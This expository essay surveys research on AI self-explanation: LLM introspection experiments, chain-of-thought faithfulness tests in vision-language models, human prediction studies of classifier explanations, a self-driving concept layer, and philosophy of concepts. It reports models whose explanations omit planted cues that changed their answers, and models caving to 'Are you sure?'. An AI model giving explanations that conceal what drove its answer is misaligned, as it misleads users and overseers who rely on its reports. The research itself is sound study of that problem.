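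Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 percent of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour more often than its old (35.4 percent against 21.7).

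These models seem to have some information about themselves that another model can't get from examples, but it is limited. Before the special training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict the length of their own replies or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in to a question like "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

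Binder and colleagues suspect that a model does this by simulating itself, working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second character. The model would then know what it will do, but not necessarily why. A driver can be certain that she would call a green octagon a stop sign and still be wrong about how she recognises one. A good enough simulation could still help identify the reasons. If a model could correctly predict its own answers for a stop sign with rounded corners, one without the red, and one with the word covered, its predictions would show which features it depends on. Binder and colleagues asked only about text, so their results don't show whether any model can do this for pictures.

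In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked about reasons more directly. The design is similar to that of the human experiment on choosing homes, whose leader, Adam Morris, was also on this team. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini learned to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo, and Thor for a refrigerator. Each character's preferences were set by random weights between −100 and +100 on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never on the weights.

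Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original versions of the models, which hadn't been trained on the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

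These figures aren't far below the human correlations for homes (0.80 and 0.86), though people were reporting on nine attributes and on their own preferences. The closest equivalent to an observer was the original model, which hadn't seen any of the choices. A different model that learned from the same 5,000 choices might report Macbeth's weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether their models introspect.

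This experiment also used text in which the attributes were already separated and named, as in the tables of homes. In a photograph of a stop sign, attributes such as "octagonal" and "red" are not separated or named.

### Cues that explanations leave out

For image tasks, researchers have mostly tested models' explanations by planting a cue, measuring whether it changes the answer, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test of this kind. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple. The researchers then added marks to the image indicating that the answer was "red", without changing the polygon. The model answered "red", and its written reasoning didn't mention the marks.

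They tested four models on scenes like this, using only scenes that the model had got right without any cue. In a second version, a written hint pointed to the same wrong answer as the marks. The table shows in how many scenes each model gave that wrong answer, and in how many of those its explanation mentioned no cue.

| Model | Scenes | Wrong with marks | No cue mentioned | Wrong with marks and hint | No cue mentioned |
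|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

For Qwen2.5, the hint made the answers slightly worse and the explanations much more open. However, 35 of the 49 explanations for wrong answers mentioned only the written hint, and just eight mentioned the visual marks. Qwen3.5 did much better. The marks did not mislead it in 40 of 48 scenes, and its explanations mentioned them in 26 of those.

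Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to describe its evidence first and acknowledge any cues. Every explanation for the polygons then mentioned at least one of the two cues, but the model still got 39 of 40 scenes wrong. On photographs with recoloured objects, the same instruction raised the share of wrong answers from 83 to 95 percent. An explanation that mentions a cue may be more honest, but it doesn't show that the cue had no effect on the answer.

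It's also unclear why Qwen2.5 didn't mention the marks. It may have recognized them as marks and left them out, or they may have affected its answer without being represented as anything it could describe. Rahimiakbar and colleagues say they can't tell from their counts which happened. The second possibility would resemble the case of the students who misjudged a cartoon animal because of one familiar part and didn't mention that part's exact look in their rules. All four models in the table are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers may not hold for the best models.

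Researchers can also remove something that was already in the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test with about 5,300 questions on some 3,400 photographs, in which an editing program removed one object, such as a backpack. Eight models answered each question before and after the edit. If $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ before the edit and $p'_k$ the probability after it, the effect of the object is

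$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

If the probabilities of three possible answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. A model that mentions every object in every picture gets no credit, because its mentions don't vary with the shifts.

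The explanations did not reliably identify which objects affected the answer. Some left out the backpack when removing it changed the answer a lot, and others mentioned it when removing it barely changed the answer. The edits caused some of the noise, since about one in eight of 141 checked examples had a faulty edit or description. But the answers shifted less when the same program redrew a picture without removing anything, so removing the objects had its own effect.

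The researchers also compared explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it. The later explanations followed the effect of the missing object more closely, even though the model can use earlier reasoning to reach its answer, while a later explanation could be pure rationalisation.

One possible reason is that a model that writes an explanation first may then base its answer more on that text than on the picture. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) supports this with tests of models whose reasoning mixes text with pieces of the image. Changing the text altered the answers considerably, while changing the pieces of image made almost no difference. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), whose tests included GPT-4o, reports that accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers covered up to 75 percent of the visual evidence. If a model gives the same answer with most of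 the evidence covered, its explanation can describe that evidence accurately without identifying what the answer was based on.

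## Studies of whether people can predict a model from its explanation

Someone who knows what a classifier's answers depend on should be able to predict them. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by showing it to people and asking which label the model will give to other images. Simulatability is how well people can make these predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an image and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the image, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the image, such as a stop sign with rounded corners. In a related test, people use explanations to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

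Testing whether people can predict a classifier from its explanation is stricter than asking whether they like the explanation. If a classifier depends on the grey post, people who read "it is red and has eight sides" will wrongly predict "stop sign" for a sign on a wooden pole, while people who read "there is a grey post" will predict correctly, even if they find the explanation silly.

But the test only works if the new images include some wooden poles. If every stop sign in them has a grey post, the false explanation predicts the labels perfectly. People's own knowledge causes a similar problem. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and names what she sees will match it 95 percent of the time.

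Human explanations can be tested the same way. Anyone who used a student's list of features to predict how she sorted the cartoon bleebs and ramuses would have been wrong on more than half of the animals that had a familiar part from the other species. The instruction sheet for sexing chicks did better, since novices who had read it tended to have difficulty with the same pictures as the experts.

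### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and trained them to predict a classifier's labels. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's labels, and most groups also saw an explanation of each label. Each session ended with all participants predicting the labels for seven new images. There were two possible labels, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

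The new images came without explanations, because an explanation can reveal the classifier's answer. If a method wrote "wolf" across the picture, people could predict "wolf" without learning anything about how the classifier works.

The explanations were heat maps from six methods, which mark the regions of an image that mattered to the label. One group got no explanation. Another got maps of whatever parts of the picture are most conspicuous, made without using the classifier at all, in case any extra picture makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues measured each method's usefulness as a ratio:

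$$\text{utility} = \frac{P(\text{prediction matches the classifier, with explanations})}{P(\text{prediction matches the classifier, without explanations})}$$

Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants after screening. The first used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the pictures, so people who relied on what they knew about dogs would do no better than guessing. The second used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses, and again half of its labels were wrong. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three sessions for some of the groups.

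| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Conspicuous regions only | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies, with a utility of 82.5/61.6, or 1.34. Its maps covered the background, so people could find the shortcut by noticing that the snow was always highlighted. Several methods gave a smaller improvement on the leaves, where people who saw only labelled examples already predicted three quarters of the labels correctly. No method helped on the foxes.

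Colin and colleagues think the foxes show a general limit of heat maps. A map shows which parts of an image affected the classification, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier depends on their width, points or colour. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike.

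A correct concept name, such as "large ears", would supply the missing information. But Colin and colleagues tested only heat maps. They cite another study, on artificial images with known biases, in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find the features a classifier relied on.

They also compared usefulness with a deletion test that removes pixels instead of concepts. Methods that did well on deletion were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. A high deletion score, like those for concept methods such as LAD and FACE, therefore doesn't guarantee that people can use the explanation, though this doesn't make faithfulness unimportant.

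### Picking the right answer out of four

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. It covered four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, which are patches from the training pictures that work rather like unnamed concepts. These two methods compare parts of the image with the prototypes and show the user which one each part resembled.

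In the main task, participants saw a picture with four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and chose the answer they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The researchers used bird species, which most people don't know well, and hid the species' names. In another task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. The table shows the results for birds, in percent.

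| Method | Believed the answer when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Chose correctly from four when the classifier was right | Chose correctly from four when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not tested |

With every explanation method, people believed more than half of the classifier's wrong answers. With Grad-CAM, they chose well among four answers when the classifier had been right, but performed close to chance when it had been wrong, which is when users most need help.

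Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four answers the classifier had chosen. When shown Grad-CAM maps for birds it had misclassified, people identified its choice 53.6 percent of the time, about twice as often as they identified the right species. So the maps gave them some information about the classifier. Perhaps the map for the classifier's choice looked the most convincing, and people took that choice to be correct.

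BagNet adds up the evidence in each category's heat map and outputs the category with the highest total, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue to predict its output. They predicted correctly for 50.4 percent of the birds BagNet classified correctly and 30 percent of those it got wrong. The maps accurately show how BagNet classifies an image, but the totals are often too close to compare by eye.

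The prototype methods had a different problem, because ProtoTree's explanation depends on the user seeing that a part of the bird resembles a certain patch. When participants rated these resemblances, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's. A user may therefore be given a true account of the decision, "this looks like that", and not see why the two look alike.

Other researchers have criticised HIVE's treatment of these methods. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, and HIVE's participants made only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues consider this kind of simplification unfair because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the activation values that the models use. These complaints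 about the comparison between methods are reasonable, but they matter less for Grad-CAM, which needed no such simplification, and people who saw its explanations still had to guess about the classifier's mistakes.

Participants liked having explanations anyway. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. They also rated their own understanding of the methods as fairly good, and lowered that rating slightly after they saw their scores.

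### Predicting a single neuron

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the prediction test to neurons instead of labels. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

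People were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks when the examples were real photographs. Feature visualisations, which are images that a program constructs, helped less. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the study. The newest designs were slightly harder to predict, although they classify images much more accurately.

The 80 percent figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which one new image was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, people's accuracy dropped sharply.

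GoogLeNet also contains the neuron that researchers described for years as detecting cats and cars. Someone who believed that description would have done well on the easy task, because cats and cars are among the things that activate the neuron strongly. If the V-shape description is better, predictions based on it would be more accurate for images such as a rounded cat's face or a V-shaped flame. Correct predictions therefore support a description only over alternatives that would have led to different predictions. Participants may not have had a description in mind at all, since they could choose the image that looked more like the nine examples.

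### Concepts that only roughly match

Concept explanations seldom fit exactly, and some of the imprecision may reflect useful generalisation. For example, a classifier that labels a person walking on railway tracks "dangerous" could be using the concept "walking on tracks" or the broader concept "being on tracks", which also covers someone standing or sitting there. The broader concept is less precise but more useful to a railway. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people distinguish this kind of generalisation from a mistake.

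Thirty-three people evaluated a railway safety system that Müller had made up. In 60 trials, they saw a scene, the system's verdict, and five image snippets described as what the AI had seen. If the scene showed someone walking on the tracks, the snippets could be of five kinds:

- People walking on tracks, which matched precisely.
- People doing various things on tracks, which generalised over the action.
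- People standing on tracks, which consistently showed the wrong action.
- People walking in various places, which lost the connection with the tracks.
- People with similar clothes, which had nothing to do with danger.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The averages were 62.8 for the precise match, 54.8 for the generalisation, 56.6 for the wrong action, 39.9 for the lost connection and 31.9 for clothes. Ratings were higher when the snippets showed someone on the tracks. But participants rated a system that seemed to have grasped the general idea no higher than one that consistently mistook walking for standing.

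Their descriptions of the snippets suggest a reason. About 94 percent of those describing generalisations mentioned the tracks, but only 37 percent mentioned what anyone was doing. The figures for descriptions of wrong actions were almost the same. Many participants probably saw "person on tracks" in both cases. They may also have noticed the wrong action and decided that it didn't matter, which would be sensible, since a person on the tracks is in danger too.

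A prediction test could separate the two kinds of concept better than a rating does. Researchers could ask participants to predict each system's verdict on a person lying on the tracks. A system with the general concept should classify this as dangerous, while one that recognises only standing people might not. Müller's design provides no correct answer to check such predictions against, because no real AI produced the verdicts. Ratings also depended heavily on whether people agreed with the verdict. For precise concepts and a verdict of "dangerous", the average rating was 90.8 among those who agreed and 40.7 among those who didn't.

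People notice some wrong concepts when they work with a real model. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants could change the concept values that a model had detected. According to the fitted statistics, a typical participant changed something in about 12 percent of the trials in which the model had got its concepts wrong, and in fewer than 3 percent of those in which it had got them right. Among participants who changed something at least once, the figures were about 35 and 10 percent. So people can tell right concepts from wrong ones to some extent, but they leave most of the wrong ones unchanged. The improvements that Koh's team got by correcting every concept with the true label therefore look even more optimistic.

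### Models as stand-ins for people

Studies with people are slow, and each new method needs its own study. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with a panel of five small vision-language models.

They first collected human opinions to compare with the panel's. Participants, mostly students, compared pairs of explanations for 300 images. The explanations in each pair came from two concept bottleneck models and listed up to five concepts each. Participants also saw the true category and both models' answers, then chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Each image had three pairs, and three people judged each pair, for a total of 2,700 judgements.

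At least two of the three people agreed in 88 percent of the comparisons, compared with 78 percent expected if they had guessed among the three possible answers. All three agreed in 31 percent of the comparisons, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing. People agree somewhat, but not strongly, about which explanations are better.

Each model on the panel then scored every explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds up the five scores and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1, so scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 9 become 0.75. Where people had a clear preference, the panel ranked the two explanations the same way 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random ranking. When all three people agreed, the panel matched them 83.3 percent of the time. With ties included, the panel matched people 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent expected by chance, and one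 of the five models alone did slightly better. Karadag and colleagues also asked the models to compare two explanations directly, but this worked badly because swapping the order of the explanations changed between 17 and 33 percent of the answers.

The panel's ratings don't measure accuracy. V2C-CBM was the most accurate of five methods on a set of 100 ImageNet categories, at 84.1 percent, but had the lowest explanation score, 0.37. CaBM had an explanation score of 0.74 and an accuracy of 75.1 percent.

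But they don't measure faithfulness either. Under a criterion called "concept faithfulness", the panel judges whether the weights "reflect plausible discriminative importance", which is a test of plausibility. The judges see only the picture, the labels and the list of concepts, so they can't check whether a concept affected the answer.

VLG-CBM shows how much the two can differ. CBX-Bench ranks it second of five methods on birds, but it stayed accurate even when De Santis and colleagues gave it concepts like "bird pizza". The panel would presumably give that version a very low score.

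Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings only compare explanations and don't prove that the best one is fully faithful. The ratings can still help reject explanations that no user would understand. A follow-up study could usefully test whether people who read the highly rated explanations predict the models better than people who read the others.

Language models can replace people in prediction tests, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may ignore the explanation and work out the answer from the input. A model that can recognise a stop sign will usually predict the label "stop sign" correctly, whatever the explanation is.

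### A concept layer in a self-driving car

Most of these participants sat at a screen and had nothing to lose if they predicted wrongly. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tested explanations on a person in the driver's seat. *Nature* published the study in 2026. They explained a motion planner, not an image classifier. The planner uses data from cameras and laser sensors to choose the car's path.

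Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), adds a concept layer in the middle of the planner. The layer turns the planner's activations into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". As in a concept bottleneck model, the last part of the planner has to choose the path from those scores. A display shows the concepts to the driver. The researchers trained the layer on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

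Kenny calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts take part in the decision. That is a good argument about the scores, but each score may also depend on things other than the concept it is named after, a problem known as leakage. In the 2024 version of the study, the concept scores weren't very accurate. The researchers trained the planner with the concept layer to imitate an older planner, but the new planner is the one that drove the car in the road tests. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 percent.

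The researchers tested the car on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety driver. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov, an engineer at Motional, says the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data.

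Removing the cone was enough to refute the driver's idea that it had stopped the car, and anyone could have done that without CW-Net. The display added a better explanation, which would lead a driver to expect the car to stop even with the cone gone, whereas a driver who blamed the cone would expect it to carry on. But the display identified only the concept that stopped the car, not what in the scene had triggered that concept.

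The car also stopped near parked vehicles. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" is harder to judge there, because stopped vehicles are in view whether or not the planner is reacting to them. The error was obvious with the cone because the road was empty.

The third case involved a cyclist. The car reliably stopped for him, so the driver thought the planner had taken him into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed near zero. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that emergency braking stopped the car when it got too close. Tomov adds that the car detected the cyclist, but the planner did not base its decisions on him. In the terms used for classifiers, the car represented the cyclist, but the planner didn't use that representation. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around cyclists.

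A simple prediction test would have missed this misunderstanding because the driver expected the car to stop, and it stopped every time. His mistake would have mattered only if the backup system had failed, or if he had relied on the planner to slow down early. A low concept score isn't conclusive on its own, since information about the cyclist could have influenced the decision through another concept. The case is convincing because later analyses confirmed that the backup system had braked the car.

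The 2024 version included a study of 120 people, but it measured how far they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken idea, and giving up a wrong idea is only a step towards predicting the car. For the published version, the researchers ran larger online studies with real situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations "significantly improved" non-experts' ability to predict what the car would do. It doesn't give the size of the improvement, and a statistically significant improvement can be small. It also matters how well people predict without explanations, because the people who learned about leaf classifiers that way still predicted three quarters of the labels.

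The road cases come from an earlier, experimental planner with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so it made large mistakes that the explanations could reveal. A better planner would make fewer mistakes, and probably subtler ones. The researchers also say that CW-Net could cover more concepts, though this wouldn't have fully explained the cyclist case, because a separate system braked the car. The display could show the driver that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, but he needed the engineers to tell him why the car had stopped.

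## Philosophical arguments about recognising without giving reasons

The safety driver in Las Vegas was wrong about why the car had stopped, and people are often wrong about why they themselves did something. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a 2018 interview with WIRED that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work, since people can't explain how they do most things either. Employers hire partly on gut feeling, he argued, and asking them for their reasons forces them to "make up a story". He said neural networks have a similar problem. A network may store what it has learned in a billion numbers, and if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a photograph, programmers would have found them long ago. He would rather regulators tested how the systems perform, for example whether a driverless car kills fewer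 people than a human driver does.

Hinton's claim about rules is better supported than his claim that people make up stories when asked to explain their decisions. If no short list of rules picks out pedestrians, any short explanation will leave something out, whoever gives it. But the undergraduate who said that birds sing and fly gave an incomplete answer without making anything up, and the people who chose between homes reported their own priorities fairly accurately. Hinton's claim about stories is much truer of the people who praised a face they had rejected.

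In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand strangers but can't say how they do it. Polanyi considered the objection that perhaps people could tell what they know if they had the means, since a witness who can't describe a suspect can often build a likeness for the police by choosing a nose, a mouth and a chin from a large set of pictures. He replied that the witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that.

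Polanyi's slogan that "we can know more than we can tell" applies trivially to an ordinary classifier, which can't tell anyone anything. A witness helping the police put together a picture of a suspect can't explain how she matched the nose, but she knows what noses are, whose face it was and why the police want to find him. Some philosophers think this other knowledge separates recognising a thing from merely reacting to it.

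### A parrot that says "That's red"

Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, asks how a person who reports that a ball is red differs from a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Both reliably sort things into red and not red. A lump of iron also sorts its surroundings, in a sense, because it rusts in some and not in others. Brandom thinks it is true but unhelpful to answer that the person is aware of what she is reporting, because we then have to explain what this awareness consists of.

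Brandom answers that she knows which claims imply "That's red" and which claims it implies. For example, a scarlet ball is red, and a red ball is coloured and not green. She doesn't need to recite any of this, but she must be able to tell good inferences from bad ones in practice. The parrot can be trained to say "That's red" and then "That's green" about the same ball, and it won't behave as if the two remarks conflict. Brandom concludes that nobody can have just one concept.

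The idea comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, whose 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* uses a thermometer where Brandom uses a parrot. A person can infer the temperature from a thermometer because it is reliable. If someone is just as reliable in saying "This is green", others can infer that something green is nearby. But Sellars thinks she doesn't know this herself unless she also knows that her saying so is a reliable sign of green things in normal conditions.

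Brandom's essay *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* retells Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop and is good at telling green ties from blue ones. Then somebody installs electric lights, and ties that seem green in the shop turn out to be blue when he takes them outside. John still feels inclined to call such a tie green, but he learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Sellars's account, he has the same inclination as before and is declining to stand by it, rather than reporting a new kind of fact about how things appear to him.

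A classifier's probability of 0.6 for "green" differs from John's hesitation because it depends only on the scores for that image. Under the electric light, the probability could just as well be 0.99. John may be as inclined to say "green" as he was in daylight, but he holds back because of something he knows about the lamps.

An ordinary classifier handles incompatible labels a little better than the parrot does. Its probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "yield sign" must lower that of at least one other label. But the formula treats every pair of labels as incompatible, even when one follows from the other. Suppose the categories are "stop sign", "traffic sign" and "tree", with scores of 5, 5 and 1. The first two each get a probability just under 0.5, although every stop sign is a traffic sign and a person would be equally sure of both. Engineers can avoid this by giving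 each label its own yes-or-no score, but then the classifier can accept "stop sign" and reject "traffic sign".

A concept bottleneck model goes somewhat further, because "octagonal" counts towards "stop sign" in its second part, but the model draws no inferences from "stop sign".

### What follows from "stop sign"

A driver who sees a stop sign on her road can infer that she has to halt, that anyone who rolled past it broke the law, and that there is an intersection ahead where the cross traffic may not stop. Brandom, following Sellars, calls such steps material inferences, which are good because of what the words mean and not because of their logical form. One of his examples is the step from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". Someone who saw no connection between a stop sign and stopping would have a poor grasp of the term, however well she could pick out the red octagons.

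The inferences from "red" mostly lead to other facts about how things look, whereas many of those from "stop sign" lead to a rule that somebody made. The paint helps drivers find the sign, but the obligation to stop comes from the authority that put it up, so a faded sign still counts, though a driver might avoid a fine if it was too faded to read.

A film prop is the opposite case. Suppose a crew puts up a red octagon that looks exactly like a stop sign on a street the city has closed for the day. Nobody has to obey it. One driver may say it isn't a real stop sign, and another may say it's a real one that isn't in force. They disagree about what to call it, but they will probably agree that what matters is who put the sign there, why, and whether the street is open to traffic. If the crew leaves it up at a junction that is open to traffic, both drivers may change their minds.

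No classifier that receives only the image can get all of these cases right. If a photograph of the prop is identical to a photograph of a genuine sign, the classifier does the same arithmetic on both and must give the same answer. A driver who has only the photograph can't tell them apart either, and she would rightly stop for a convincing prop. But she can withdraw the label when someone tells her about the film crew, and she knows that such information is a reason to withdraw it. The classifier can't be told about the film crew because it has no input for that information.

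### Justifying a label and describing its cause

Suppose a driver stops at a junction on a wet evening, and her passenger asks what makes her think there is a stop sign. "It has eight sides and it says STOP," she answers. Suppose also that an experimenter could show she had started braking before she could make out the corners or the letters, because she had seen a red patch at the usual height near the usual corner. Her knowledge of the sign's shape and wording does not depend on how she recognised it.

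Her answer is false as a description of what caused her to brake, but it is a good justification of the label. The sign does have eight sides and the word on it, those features do mark stop signs, and her passenger can check them by looking. The passenger's question could have meant "What made you react?" or "What entitles you to call it that?", and people seldom say which they mean.

Sellars's essay supports keeping these questions separate. In his view, when we say that somebody knows something, we are placing her in what he calls "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to, rather than describing an event inside her. He does require her to know that she is a reliable judge of such things, but she can know that without knowing how her visual system works. A chick sexer would meet this requirement even if he had the wrong theory about the bead,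 because he has years of hatchery records showing that the chicks he calls cockerels usually are.

Hinton could be right both that people often invent the causes of their judgements and that networks have no simple rules to report. There could still be a difference between a driver and an ordinary classifier, because only the driver can defend, qualify and withdraw the label.

Still, a justification needs some causal connection to the judgement it supports. If the driver walked up to the thing, found a red balloon tied to a post, and still called it a stop sign, the eight sides she mentioned would be playing no part in her judgement. Her reasons should be able to change her mind afterwards, even if they didn't cause her first reaction. An experimenter can test this causal claim, and people don't always pass. Most of Hannah and Brooks's students who had given only a list of features kept their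 wrong answer even after describing the evidence against it. The board-game players were worse off than the driver, because the feature they cited wasn't true of every bleeb, so their answer also failed as a justification.

We also can't tell from a good justification when the driver will go wrong. If she brakes for red patches near corners, she will eventually brake for a red balloon, and we can predict that only if we know what causes her to brake. Someone contesting a traffic fine needs to know whether there was a stop sign and what it required of him, while an engineer who wants to prevent missed signs needs to know what drivers react to.

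For the classifier that depends on the grey post, "it is red and has eight sides" misstates the cause of the label but could be an excellent justification for it. Hendricks and colleagues openly wanted their bird system to give justifications of this kind. But a sentence that can't affect the label doesn't do what a person's justification does. Their system gave a justification for "painted bunting" when shown a picture of a swallow. A bird-watcher who had to defend that label would look for the bunting's red belly, fail to find it, and drop the claim.

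### Buckner on abstraction

Brandom's contrast groups image classifiers with rusting iron. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks deep networks deserve more credit, for reasons that go back to a dispute about the general idea of a triangle.

John Locke held that a person can have a general idea of a triangle that isn't an idea of any one type, such as equilateral or scalene. George Berkeley objected that every triangle has a definite shape, so an idea of one must too. Sellars points out in his essay that Locke, Berkeley and David Hume all assumed that the mind can notice specific kinds, such as a particular shade of crimson, and argued only about how it gets from there to general ones.

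Buckner argued in 2018 that deep convolutional networks show how a system can get from particular examples to general categories without any mysterious extra faculty, through a process he calls transformational abstraction. In the networks he discusses, some layers detect features and others pool the results, usually by keeping only the largest activation from a few neighbouring positions. Suppose a unit that detects vertical edges has activations of (0, 7, 0, 0) at four neighbouring positions. If the edge moves slightly to the right, they might become (0, 0, 0, 7). The pooled value is 7 both times, so the next layer receives the same input despite the shift. That layer detects combinations of the pooled features, another layer pools those, and so on.

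After enough rounds, photographs of a chair from different angles can produce similar activations, even though their pixels have little in common. The category "chair" is then something like a region in the space of possible activations. The region for "triangle" would cover all types of triangle, as Locke wanted, while each point in it would come from a triangle with a definite shape, as Berkeley wanted.

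A classifier gives the same label to thousands of images it has never received before, and Buckner's account explains how it can. Iron and thermostats do nothing like this. Experiments are needed to find out what the network abstracts away from, and their results are mixed. Feather's metamers show that networks discard much of what people consider essential. A network that classifies by texture has also abstracted, but not to shape.

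Sellars would accept the mechanism but deny that it gives the network any awareness of triangles as a kind, because he held that all awareness of kinds depends on language. This view is hard to accept for a dog that recognises other dogs, or for a baby. Anyone who thinks the dog has some concept of a dog will find Buckner's kind of abstraction a better starting point than Brandom's inferences. But this abstraction achieves less than the driver does, because a genuine stop sign and a good prop look alike, and any abstraction from looks alone will put them in the same region.

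### Does a vision-language model meet Brandom's standard?

The parrot is no longer a fair comparison for a good current vision-language model. If someone shows the model a photograph of a stop sign on a film set, with the cameras in view, and asks whether a passing driver would have to stop, it will answer that the sign is probably a prop and that it would matter whether the street was open to traffic. It will also give a sensible answer if asked what would follow if the crew left the sign up.

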